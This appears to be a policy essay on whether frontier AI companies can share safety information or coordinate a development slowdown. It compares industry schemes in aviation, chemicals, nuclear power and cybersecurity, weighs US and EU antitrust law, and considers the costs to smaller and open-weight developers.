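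American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and by 2000 about 88%. This is an indirect measure of safety, but a plant that keeps breaking down or shutting itself off in an emergency can't produce that much. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American plant belonged to it. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and by the 1990s competition in electricity markets rewarded plants that ran more of the time.

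INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the metal covering the reactor, leaving about a quarter of an inch. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, blames managers who put off cleaning and inspection because of cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years by then, but peer inspection hadn't made every company willing to lose money by looking for problems.

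### Cybersecurity: many listeners and few contributors

The cybersecurity schemes are the closest to what the Frontier Model Forum does. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged banks, electricity companies and other important industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that notices an attack might send its centre the address of the attacker's server or a copy of the malicious file. Staff at the centre check it and warn other members, often without naming the bank. Each warning has a colour code that shows how widely recipients can share it.

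These warnings can be valuable to everyone, because a criminal who attacks one bank will often try the same trick on another. They also reveal little about a bank's products. But joining is usually voluntary, and a member can read the warnings without sending any. In 2003, Gordon and colleagues modelled this kind of free riding with these centres in mind. Their model predicted that companies would share nothing if left to themselves, but in practice companies have shared some information.

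The centres rarely publish how much each member contributes, so there is little direct evidence of free riding inside them. The best figures come from a related government service, Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets companies and sharing centres exchange technical details of attacks with federal agencies. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending information, although well over 100 had signed up to receive it.

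The others were not necessarily being selfish, since some had nothing new to report or lacked the staff to prepare reports, and a sharing centre could contribute on behalf of many members. Still, the service depended on a few contributors. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the number of threat indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after an important federal agency stopped sending them.

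Congress and regulators tried to remove companies' reasons for not sharing information. In 2014 the competition authorities issued a statement to reassure companies, and a 2015 law protected them from some lawsuits over sharing. The service had these protections from the start, yet few companies contributed. Protecting companies that share is therefore probably not enough if companies lose nothing by receiving information without contributing any.

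The sharing centres survive partly because membership fees pay for analysts who find threats themselves, so members get useful information even when other members share nothing. The Forum could also pay staff to look for jailbreaks that affect several members' models. Its warnings would then depend less on companies choosing to send them, though the staff couldn't uncover accidents inside a company.

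### Is AI like aviation?

In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, cited the airline industry as a precedent for his company's safety work with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) had already recommended copying aviation's practice of sharing information about failures. Whether AI companies can do so depends on how similar their situation is to that of airlines or the other three industries.

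| | Aviation | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Somewhat | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Yes, severely | Somewhat, as attackers reuse their methods | Probably, but rivals may also win its customers |
| Can companies share safety information without losing an advantage? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Only some of it |
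| Does a regulator stand behind the scheme? | Yes | It regulates plants but doesn't enforce the codes | Yes | In some industries | No US federal AI regulator |
| Is the harm visible? | Crashes are, but near misses often aren't | Explosions are, and companies must report emissions | Accidents are, but slow damage isn't | Often not for months | Often not |
| Do foreign rivals matter? | Little on domestic routes | Yes, through trade | Hardly at all | Hardly, though foreign attackers do | A great deal |

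Lehane's comparison works well for the break-ins at the contractor Irregular. Several AI companies relied on the same faulty test environment, just as several airlines relied on the same confusing approach to Dulles. None of them gained a commercial advantage by keeping the fault secret. A system like NASA's could let an engineer at any of the companies or the contractor report such a fault without fear of punishment.

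The comparison with airlines is weaker for dangers in the models themselves, because AI companies are more like aircraft makers. Airlines buy similar planes from the same few manufacturers and compete mainly on price, routes and service, so a report about a confusing runway reveals little that would help a competitor. AI companies design the product they sell, and a detailed report about its flaws can reveal how they built it.

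Aircraft makers have not always been so open. In 2017, Boeing learned that a cockpit alert didn't work on many of its 737 MAX aircraft, but it told the FAA only after one of them crashed in October 2018. Boeing's delay is a better guide than the airlines' record to how an AI company might treat an embarrassing flaw in a new model.

Information sharing in aviation also works alongside a regulator that can change routes, order repairs and ground aircraft. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements for AI as well. But Claims Journal reported that Congress was unlikely to pass any before the end of the year, and that President Trump was vehemently opposed to guardrails on AI. Until such requirements pass, an American AI exchange has more in common with early Responsible Care than with aviation or INPO.

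AI companies might not see a rival's accident as a threat to themselves. A serious accident could bring regulation on all of them, but after a smaller one, customers can move to a rival's model. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they couldn't win customers from one another this way. This made it much easier for them to let one another's engineers inspect their plants and to tell each other who was doing badly.

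Harm from AI can also be harder to see. After a crash, everyone knows that something went wrong, and investigators can work backwards to find the cause. But Anthropic's earliest break-in at Irregular went unnoticed for about three months. In the chemical industry, the law already required companies to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could discover that the program wasn't speeding up improvement. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI accidents, so an ineffective AI exchange could look successful for years.

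The largest difference between AI and industries like aviation and nuclear power is foreign competition. Foreign airlines have to meet safety standards to land in the United States, and the law keeps them off most domestic routes. A nuclear plant in France can't take customers from one in Ohio. But a Chinese company can release an open-weight model without joining an American safety exchange or asking a regulator for permission, and Americans can download it the same day.

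## Does competition law allow it?

American AI companies can probably share most safety information legally, but an agreement to slow down might be illegal even if it prevented a disaster. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is based on the idea that customers do best when rivals make their own decisions about prices and products, whereas companies in a safety agreement would make some of those decisions together.

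### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only when there is an agreement. If Anthropic finds a danger in its next model and delays the release, and Google hears about this and decides for itself to delay too, neither company has broken section 1. But if they promise each other to wait until March, they have made an agreement, even if nobody writes it down.

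Courts condemn some kinds of agreements between competitors outright, or "per se", without asking whether the companies had good reasons. The main examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also has benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less harmful way.

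Safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts are also unlikely to accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous in AI. But he says they might be more lenient about a monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies.

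AI companies could still argue that testing models together gives customers a better product, a benefit courts recognise. They would find it harder to argue that customers benefit from waiting longer for a product.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases under competition law, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue too, and so can customers, who can claim three times their losses. A promise by federal officials not to sue therefore removes only part of the risk.

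### Why exchanging information can be illegal

Companies can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of cardboard box makers that had told each other their latest prices on request. They hadn't promised to charge the same, but knowing each other's prices made them less likely to undercut one another.

Something similar could happen with AI release dates. Suppose two companies are rushing to launch a model in June because each fears the other will launch first. If they tell each other that they won't be ready until September, both can stop rushing, and neither has to cut the price of its old model over the summer. Customers then wait longer for a better model and pay more in the meantime.

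From a safety point of view, the exchange might be meant to let companies relax. A company that knows it has three more months can use them for testing. The reassurance that could make an AI race safer is therefore hard to separate from the loss of rivalry that competition law tries to prevent.

Sending the information through a trusted intermediary may not solve this. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling in which a federal appeals court revived a case against casino hotels in Atlantic City. Guests allege that the hotels fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into the same pricing software and largely followed its recommendations. In August 2025, another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both rulings depended on whether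 the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

A warning about a jailbreak is very different from a room price, so these cases don't threaten the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of such warnings. They would matter more if the Forum began to collect its members' training schedules.

US antitrust agencies once had guidance for health care providers that wanted to compare prices and wages through surveys. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute to each figure, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. AI companies could still reduce their legal risk by averaging their data and delaying its release, but they can no longer rely on a fixed formula.

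### From safest to riskiest

Felstead's 2025 paper and a legal analysis published on Mondaq, a site that carries lawyers' articles, suggest roughly this order:

| Activity | Legal risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Telling rivals about a vulnerability | Very low, because the information is technical and helps them fix their products | Including plans for an unreleased product |
| Developing common test methods | Low, if each company can still run other tests and decide what to do about the results | Designing tests to keep out competitors, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
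| Testing each other's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Learning a rival's launch date or planned prices |
| Telling rivals about training schedules | Substantial, because they can predict each other's launches | Exchanging schedules privately before training begins |
| Agreeing to delay a release | High, because a court might condemn it outright as a limit on output | Making it binding, with monitoring and penalties |

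Good intentions would not make every kind of cooperation legal. Suppose two companies agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that each could afford more safety research. Felstead warns that a court could still condemn the agreement outright as price fixing.

The risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. It has four versions:

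1. **Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.** This carries little legal risk, because the companies haven't agreed on anything.
2. **The companies sign a contract to pause.** The risk is considerable, since they are promising each other to limit what they develop and sell.
3. **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** It promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure at any of the companies. This is easier to defend, especially if the tests leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure would still hold back another's product.
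4. **A law requires them all to pause.** Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work are also evidence a plaintiff's lawyer would look for to show an illegal agreement. These features are firm promises, a duty to notify the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating, which companies would need in order to trust each other.

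Using embedded evaluators could be lawful or unlawful, depending on their role. An evaluator who checks whether one company follows its own safety policy doesn't require any agreement between rivals. If several companies used the same evaluators to enforce a joint limit on their progress, the arrangement would resemble the third version above. Similarly, OpenAI can publish its perplexity figures on its own, but an agreement among companies to improve no faster than a certain rate could be a limit on output.

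### The argument over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between AI companies. The government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part in them, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He wanted companies to coordinate because he thought commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety.

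Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google and his own company didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. This seems to contradict Amodei, but the two may have meant different conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Both men could be right if companies may exchange warnings and test results without a waiver but need one to discuss slowing down together.

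Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that he is very suspicious when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was speaking for himself rather than the agency. He called the combination "moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be protecting their position from challengers. New regulations can make it harder for competitors to enter a market, and an exemption would then let the existing companies stop competing with each other. The Indian Express reports that some smaller competitors also criticised the proposal.

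Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and said that anyone at a frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". He also alluded to the 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks.

Two officials from the Biden administration thought that existing law was enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that the government could already act against dangerous or defective products, under laws that don't exempt AI companies. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products. He also said they didn't need an exemption for genuine safety work, because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

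These are good arguments against a waiver for exchanging warnings, but weaker ones against a waiver for slowing down. Kanter is right that companies don't need to coordinate if each can make its own model safe and the law punishes it for failing. But Amodei worries that a company that takes the time to make its model safe will fall behind one that doesn't. Neither Khan nor Kanter seems to have said that rivals could lawfully solve that problem by agreeing to slow down together.

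Ferguson also has reason to ask how narrow the waiver would be. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. There is a precedent for his suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

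Antitrust specialists mostly share the officials' doubts about an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects experts' anonymous answers to a question about companies slowing down or coordinating their releases. The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption but that agency guidance would be useful. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't say how many people answered, so these views may not represent the profession.

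### The first lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence includes Amodei's essay, the approving replies that leaders of the other three companies posted the same day, and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that employees had signed in July.

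The plaintiffs have at least two difficulties. First, the public replies alone don't show that anyone promised to delay a model, since a company can agree with a rival's opinion without agreeing to act on it. Second, the employees' letter is even weaker evidence, because it asked the government to act, and US courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law.

Subscribers might also have difficulty showing that the slowdown harmed them. In a separate case about Google's search agreements, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search products would have been available without the agreements. AI subscribers might similarly have to show that they would have received better models sooner without the slowdown.

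So far, the court has dealt with procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the company. That decision doesn't show whether the companies had an illegal agreement, but the case already shows that discussing a slowdown in public can get a company sued.

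### Does uncertainty deter cooperation?

Felstead (2025) argues that legal uncertainty can prevent cooperation that a court would have allowed. He thinks joint testing, incident sharing and joint work on models would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. But a company can't be sure until a court has weighed the facts, and by then the case may have lasted years and damaged the company's reputation.

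Even a small risk of a lawsuit can deter a company from sharing safety information. Suppose an exchange of safety information is worth $3 million to a company but carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing $200 million. The expected cost is $4 million, so the company's lawyers would advise against the exchange. They would do so even if it were worth $50 million to the public, because most of that benefit would go to people outside the company.

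The evidence that legal uncertainty discourages AI companies from cooperating is mainly what the companies say, such as Anthropic's request for guidance. But the Forum has run its exchange since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. The uncertainty hasn't stopped companies from cooperating, though it may have made them share less.

Companies might also exaggerate their legal fears to avoid sharing information. They could check whether those fears are justified by asking the Justice Department about a specific plan. When Felstead wrote his paper in 2025, none seemed to have done so. He suggests they may have feared an inconclusive answer, which would have left them less certain and perhaps under investigation.

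### What could make cooperation safer?

Miller argues that existing law allows companies more joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Companies can reduce their legal risk in several ways, but most of these protect information exchanges much better than a joint slowdown.

In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a malicious program or a method of defending against it, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement wasn't written for AI, but information about jailbreaks is similar enough that companies can take some reassurance from it. It doesn't settle whether they can discuss their models' capabilities, release dates or pace of development.

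A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a **business review letter** saying whether the department would sue. The department can say that it doesn't currently intend to sue, say that it would, or decline to answer. This would suit a specific proposal, such as a contract for testing each other's models. Even after a favourable answer, the department could change its mind, and states and customers could still sue. The FTC's advisory opinions serve a similar purpose.

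**Research joint-venture law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the earlier example, they would risk $100 million instead of $300 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover jointly designed safety tests and shared technical benchmarks.

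The act also covers organisations that develop standards, which could help the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But it protects only the organisation itself, not the companies that take part. The act excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

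**New guidelines.** From 2000 until December 2024, the two agencies had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These included "safety zones", such as one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less and another for joint research when at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. The leading AI companies would probably have been too dominant to qualify. In the first half of 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. New ones could explain which exchanges are acceptable and when a pause might be judged under the rule of reason. Courts might find them persuasive but wouldn't have to follow them, and a later administration could withdraw them.

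**A statutory exemption.** Only Congress can give companies firm protection from private lawsuits as well as federal ones. It did so in 2015 for companies that exchange information or assistance to deal with cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, which would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. Felstead supports the idea. The draft plainly covers warnings, but it is less clear that a promise to delay a model would count as "assistance". If Congress wanted to permit pauses, it would have to say so and prevent companies from using them to keep prices high.

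Congress could also avoid the problem by limiting the pace of development directly. Amodei seems to prefer this. In his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI, because regulation would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have issued guidance or a review letter about safety cooperation between AI companies. A Justice Department task force that Woodward jointly leads produced AI guidance, published on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that it concerns how prosecutors assess companies' internal compliance programmes. It is less clear whether anyone in Congress has introduced an exemption bill. Amodei's second essay, published in November, sets out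 principles for AI legislation, so the companies may learn from Congress, instead of the antitrust agencies, whether they can cooperate on safety.

### European law

An American waiver would not protect companies in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that EU officials can pursue companies over an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

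The rules on secret exchanges are strict. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. If a company receives a rival's sensitive plans and stays in the market, the court presumes that it took them into account unless it can show otherwise. An AI company that received a rival's unpublished release date could therefore face legal trouble even if it had promised nothing in return.

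A case about diesel cars shows how safety standards could break EU law. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust gases. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had also agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and had assured each other that none would clean emissions better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. But the Commission accepted the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

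AI companies could similarly agree on a common safety test, but each should remain free to exceed the standard. The case also shows that an agreement to limit technical progress can be illegal even if it doesn't involve prices, so a joint slowdown could be illegal too.

Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only the restrictions needed to achieve these gains, and leave enough competition in the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, although the Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions. An agreement to share information about vulnerabilities should meet the conditions fairly easily. A pause by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last one.

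The EU also has an exemption for joint research, but competitors can normally use it only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and it doesn't cover agreements to limit output or sales. Companies can report some safety information without an agreement with their rivals, because the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the authorities.

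## What would it mean for smaller and open-weight developers?

Even a lawful agreement between the leading AI companies could harm their smaller competitors, and Ferguson's warning about barriers to entry is one version of this worry. A smaller developer could lose out in four ways:

- It could face compliance costs that are much the same for every company, and so take a larger share of its revenue.
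- It could miss safety information that the larger companies exchange.
- It could have to meet standards that suit the leaders' products better than its own.
- It could have to disclose the one thing it does better than they do.

Open-weight developers have some of the same problems, but they aren't all small. *Patience on AI* reports that in October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model so far (Patience, 2026).

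### What the critics object to

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied to Amodei's essay in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Gomez accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails. He objects to a few dominant companies both writing the rules for everyone and deciding how fast the technology progresses, which he calls "a cartel by any other name".

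He offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules. It recognised three rating agencies and published no criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave their top rating to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their cars, because cars were complex and safety-critical.

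The rating agencies are the more useful comparison, because a safety body might also approve a few evaluators without explaining how others could qualify. Congress required clear criteria for rating agencies in 2006, and several more have registered since, but the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. If AI companies want competition among evaluators, they should probably publish their approval criteria at the start.

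Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own machines, so that no foreign company or government can switch them off. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline, and Cohere received a rush of enquiries, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Cohere also isn't tiny, since its planned merger with the German company Aleph Alpha values the two together at about $20 billion.

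Cohere's CEO does want AI to be regulated. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report his view that solutions will come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate. But government rules can also be expensive to follow, so his position mainly addresses who writes the standards.

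Open-weight developers are more worried about restrictions on what they can release. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, and within two weeks the number of companies that had signed it grew from 25 to more than 270, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Another letter, on behalf of 179 start-ups, described access to foreign open-weight models as a matter of commercial survival. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere signed the first letter, whose signatories also asked for legal and commercial measures against distillation instead of limits on open models.

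Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He proposed mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. AI Central points out that his proposals also suit Anthropic's business.

### What would compliance cost?

AI companies publish little about what safety evaluations and audits cost. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years ($200 million a year) to act as an evaluator. The figure comes from an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, so it is only a rough guide.

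Cohere reportedly has annual recurring revenue of $240 million, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI*. For comparison, assume a large developer has revenue of $50 billion. Assume also that a basic safety programme costs $6 million a year: $4 million for ten specialists and $2 million for outside tests of one major release.

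| | Large developer (assumed revenue of $50 billion) | Small developer (revenue of $240 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract of $200 million a year | 0.4% of revenue | 83% of revenue |
| Basic programme of $6 million a year (assumed) | 0.012% of revenue | 2.5% of revenue |

A company of Cohere's size wouldn't buy the larger contract, so it is fairer to compare the 2.5% of revenue it would spend on the basic programme with the 0.4% a large developer would spend on the larger contract. The smaller company's share is still about six times as high. It could probably afford this, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million couldn't.

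The cost also matters more to developers with smaller training budgets. A company that spends $100 million on training a model can probably find another $6 million to check that it is safe. For a team that trains a good model for $5 million, the same checks would more than double its total cost.

Sharing tests would help smaller developers by reducing what each has to spend. Suppose a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons costs $3 million to develop, and 20 companies need one. If they split the cost equally, each pays $150,000. A speaker quoted in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* similarly argues that smaller firms can use international standards instead of building their own systems for managing risk. But companies can't share all the work, because someone still has to try to get round each new model's safeguards.

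Small companies may also struggle to hire evaluators. An early draft of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, would have required audits only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. While evaluators are scarce, a few very large contracts could leave small developers waiting or paying more.

### Could small developers get the warnings?

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum take part in its exchange of warnings. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* include evidence that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, published guidelines for dealing with the models' risks, and safety reviews that could delay a release. Members must also promise to support the Forum financially for at least three years.

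A company can meet the capability requirement without matching the newest models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 60 on a test and the newest model scores 80, a company whose model scores 65 would meet the requirement. For many start-ups, the fees and staff time are probably larger obstacles.

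A small company may need warnings more than the members do, since it has fewer people looking for jailbreaks and a jailbreak for one model can work on others. It doesn't need full membership to receive them. The Frontier Model Forum hopes its exchange will eventually support work with the wider field.

One reason for caution is that a larger group is more likely to leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak, sending it to five other members carries a 5% risk of a leak, and sending it to 120 companies carries a 70% risk. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed its own safety guidelines in August, has about that many members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

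The Forum could limit the risk by testing the jailbreak on small developers' models itself and sending details only to companies whose models have the flaw.

Open-weight developers would benefit less from some warnings. A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak for all its customers at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it. A warning is therefore most valuable to an open-weight developer before it releases the model.

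### Whose methods would become the standard?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would decide which models need evaluating. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article on The Information's reporting, the planners don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. The standards could apply to these developers later if their models become capable enough. The membership rules are undecided, and some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will have little say in the standards.

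Missing the first round would save these developers money, but they might later have to follow standards they had no part in writing. Meta's absence is partly a choice. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

A standard can unintentionally favour the leading companies. Suppose it requires companies to screen every prompt for signs of weapons research. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because their models run on servers they control. Meta can't do it for people who run Muse Spark Open on their own computers. A standard could instead require a result, such as a limit on how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, and let each company choose how to achieve it.

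Open-weight developers would still find the result harder to achieve, because testers would have to assume that users could remove the safeguards. That isn't necessarily unfair, since users often can. Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risk. This seems right, so critics of restrictions have to say which of the two they would give up.

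The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. One critic conceded that the bill wouldn't kill open source but objected that the regulator could change the thresholds. Small developers have reason to worry about that. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by specifying the grounds for changing a threshold and requiring long notice before any change.

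The planners reportedly took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, as their model (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA reserves some seats on its board for small firms. The new body could also reserve seats for small firms, with at least one for an open-weight developer.

### Would disclosure help larger rivals catch up?

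Suppose a small company discovers a way to train models with 20% less computing power. This saves it $2 million on a training run that would have cost $10 million. A larger rival that learned the method would save $1 billion on training that would have cost $5 billion. Equal disclosure can therefore help the larger company much more.

But existing laws don't require companies to disclose this kind of information. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires smaller frontier developers to publish a short report with each new model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Companies can redact trade secrets, but they must explain why as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

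The danger would be greater if an agreement covered training plans, as Belfield's list does. A company that announced a very capable model and a very small training run would tell its rivals that there was a method worth looking for. Small developers could reasonably refuse to share their compute figures with competitors while still reporting jailbreaks and accidents.

### Who is covered?

Rules for AI developers mostly set thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, or what the model can do. California and New York count training operations and reserve their heavier duties for high-revenue companies. The details for New York come from DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

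| Scheme | Threshold | What it means for smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Below $500 million in revenue, a short report for each new model and notice of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report a serious incident |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations, or if the European Commission decides that a model is comparable | Lighter duties below that level, with some exemptions for open-source models |
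| Frontier Model Forum | Better than any model widely deployed for 12 months, plus safety and funding conditions | Companies that don't qualify can't join the exchange |
| Planned standards body, as reported | A level of capability that the body would set | Not yet decided |

The American thresholds exempt many small companies. Cohere concentrates on smaller models for businesses, so it probably has no obligations under either state law. New York's law also doesn't cover companies that only use someone else's model or adapt their products to it.

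This is a good answer to the claim in The American Conservative that regulation would strangle new companies, at least for these two laws. It is a weaker answer to Gomez, because a bank might require every supplier to meet the leaders' standard even if the law didn't, and a small company could still end up following rules its competitors wrote.

In the two states, companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and regularly report on risks from models they use internally. New York makes them pay a share of the oversight office's costs as well. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.0025% for one that earns $50 billion. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue would make the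 percentage the same for every company.

### When a small developer has a dangerous model

A compute threshold that protects small companies can also miss a dangerous model. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 10²⁵. The new model would be just as dangerous but would fall well below the American threshold.

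A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, its 2024 open-weight model, give about 3 × 10²⁴.

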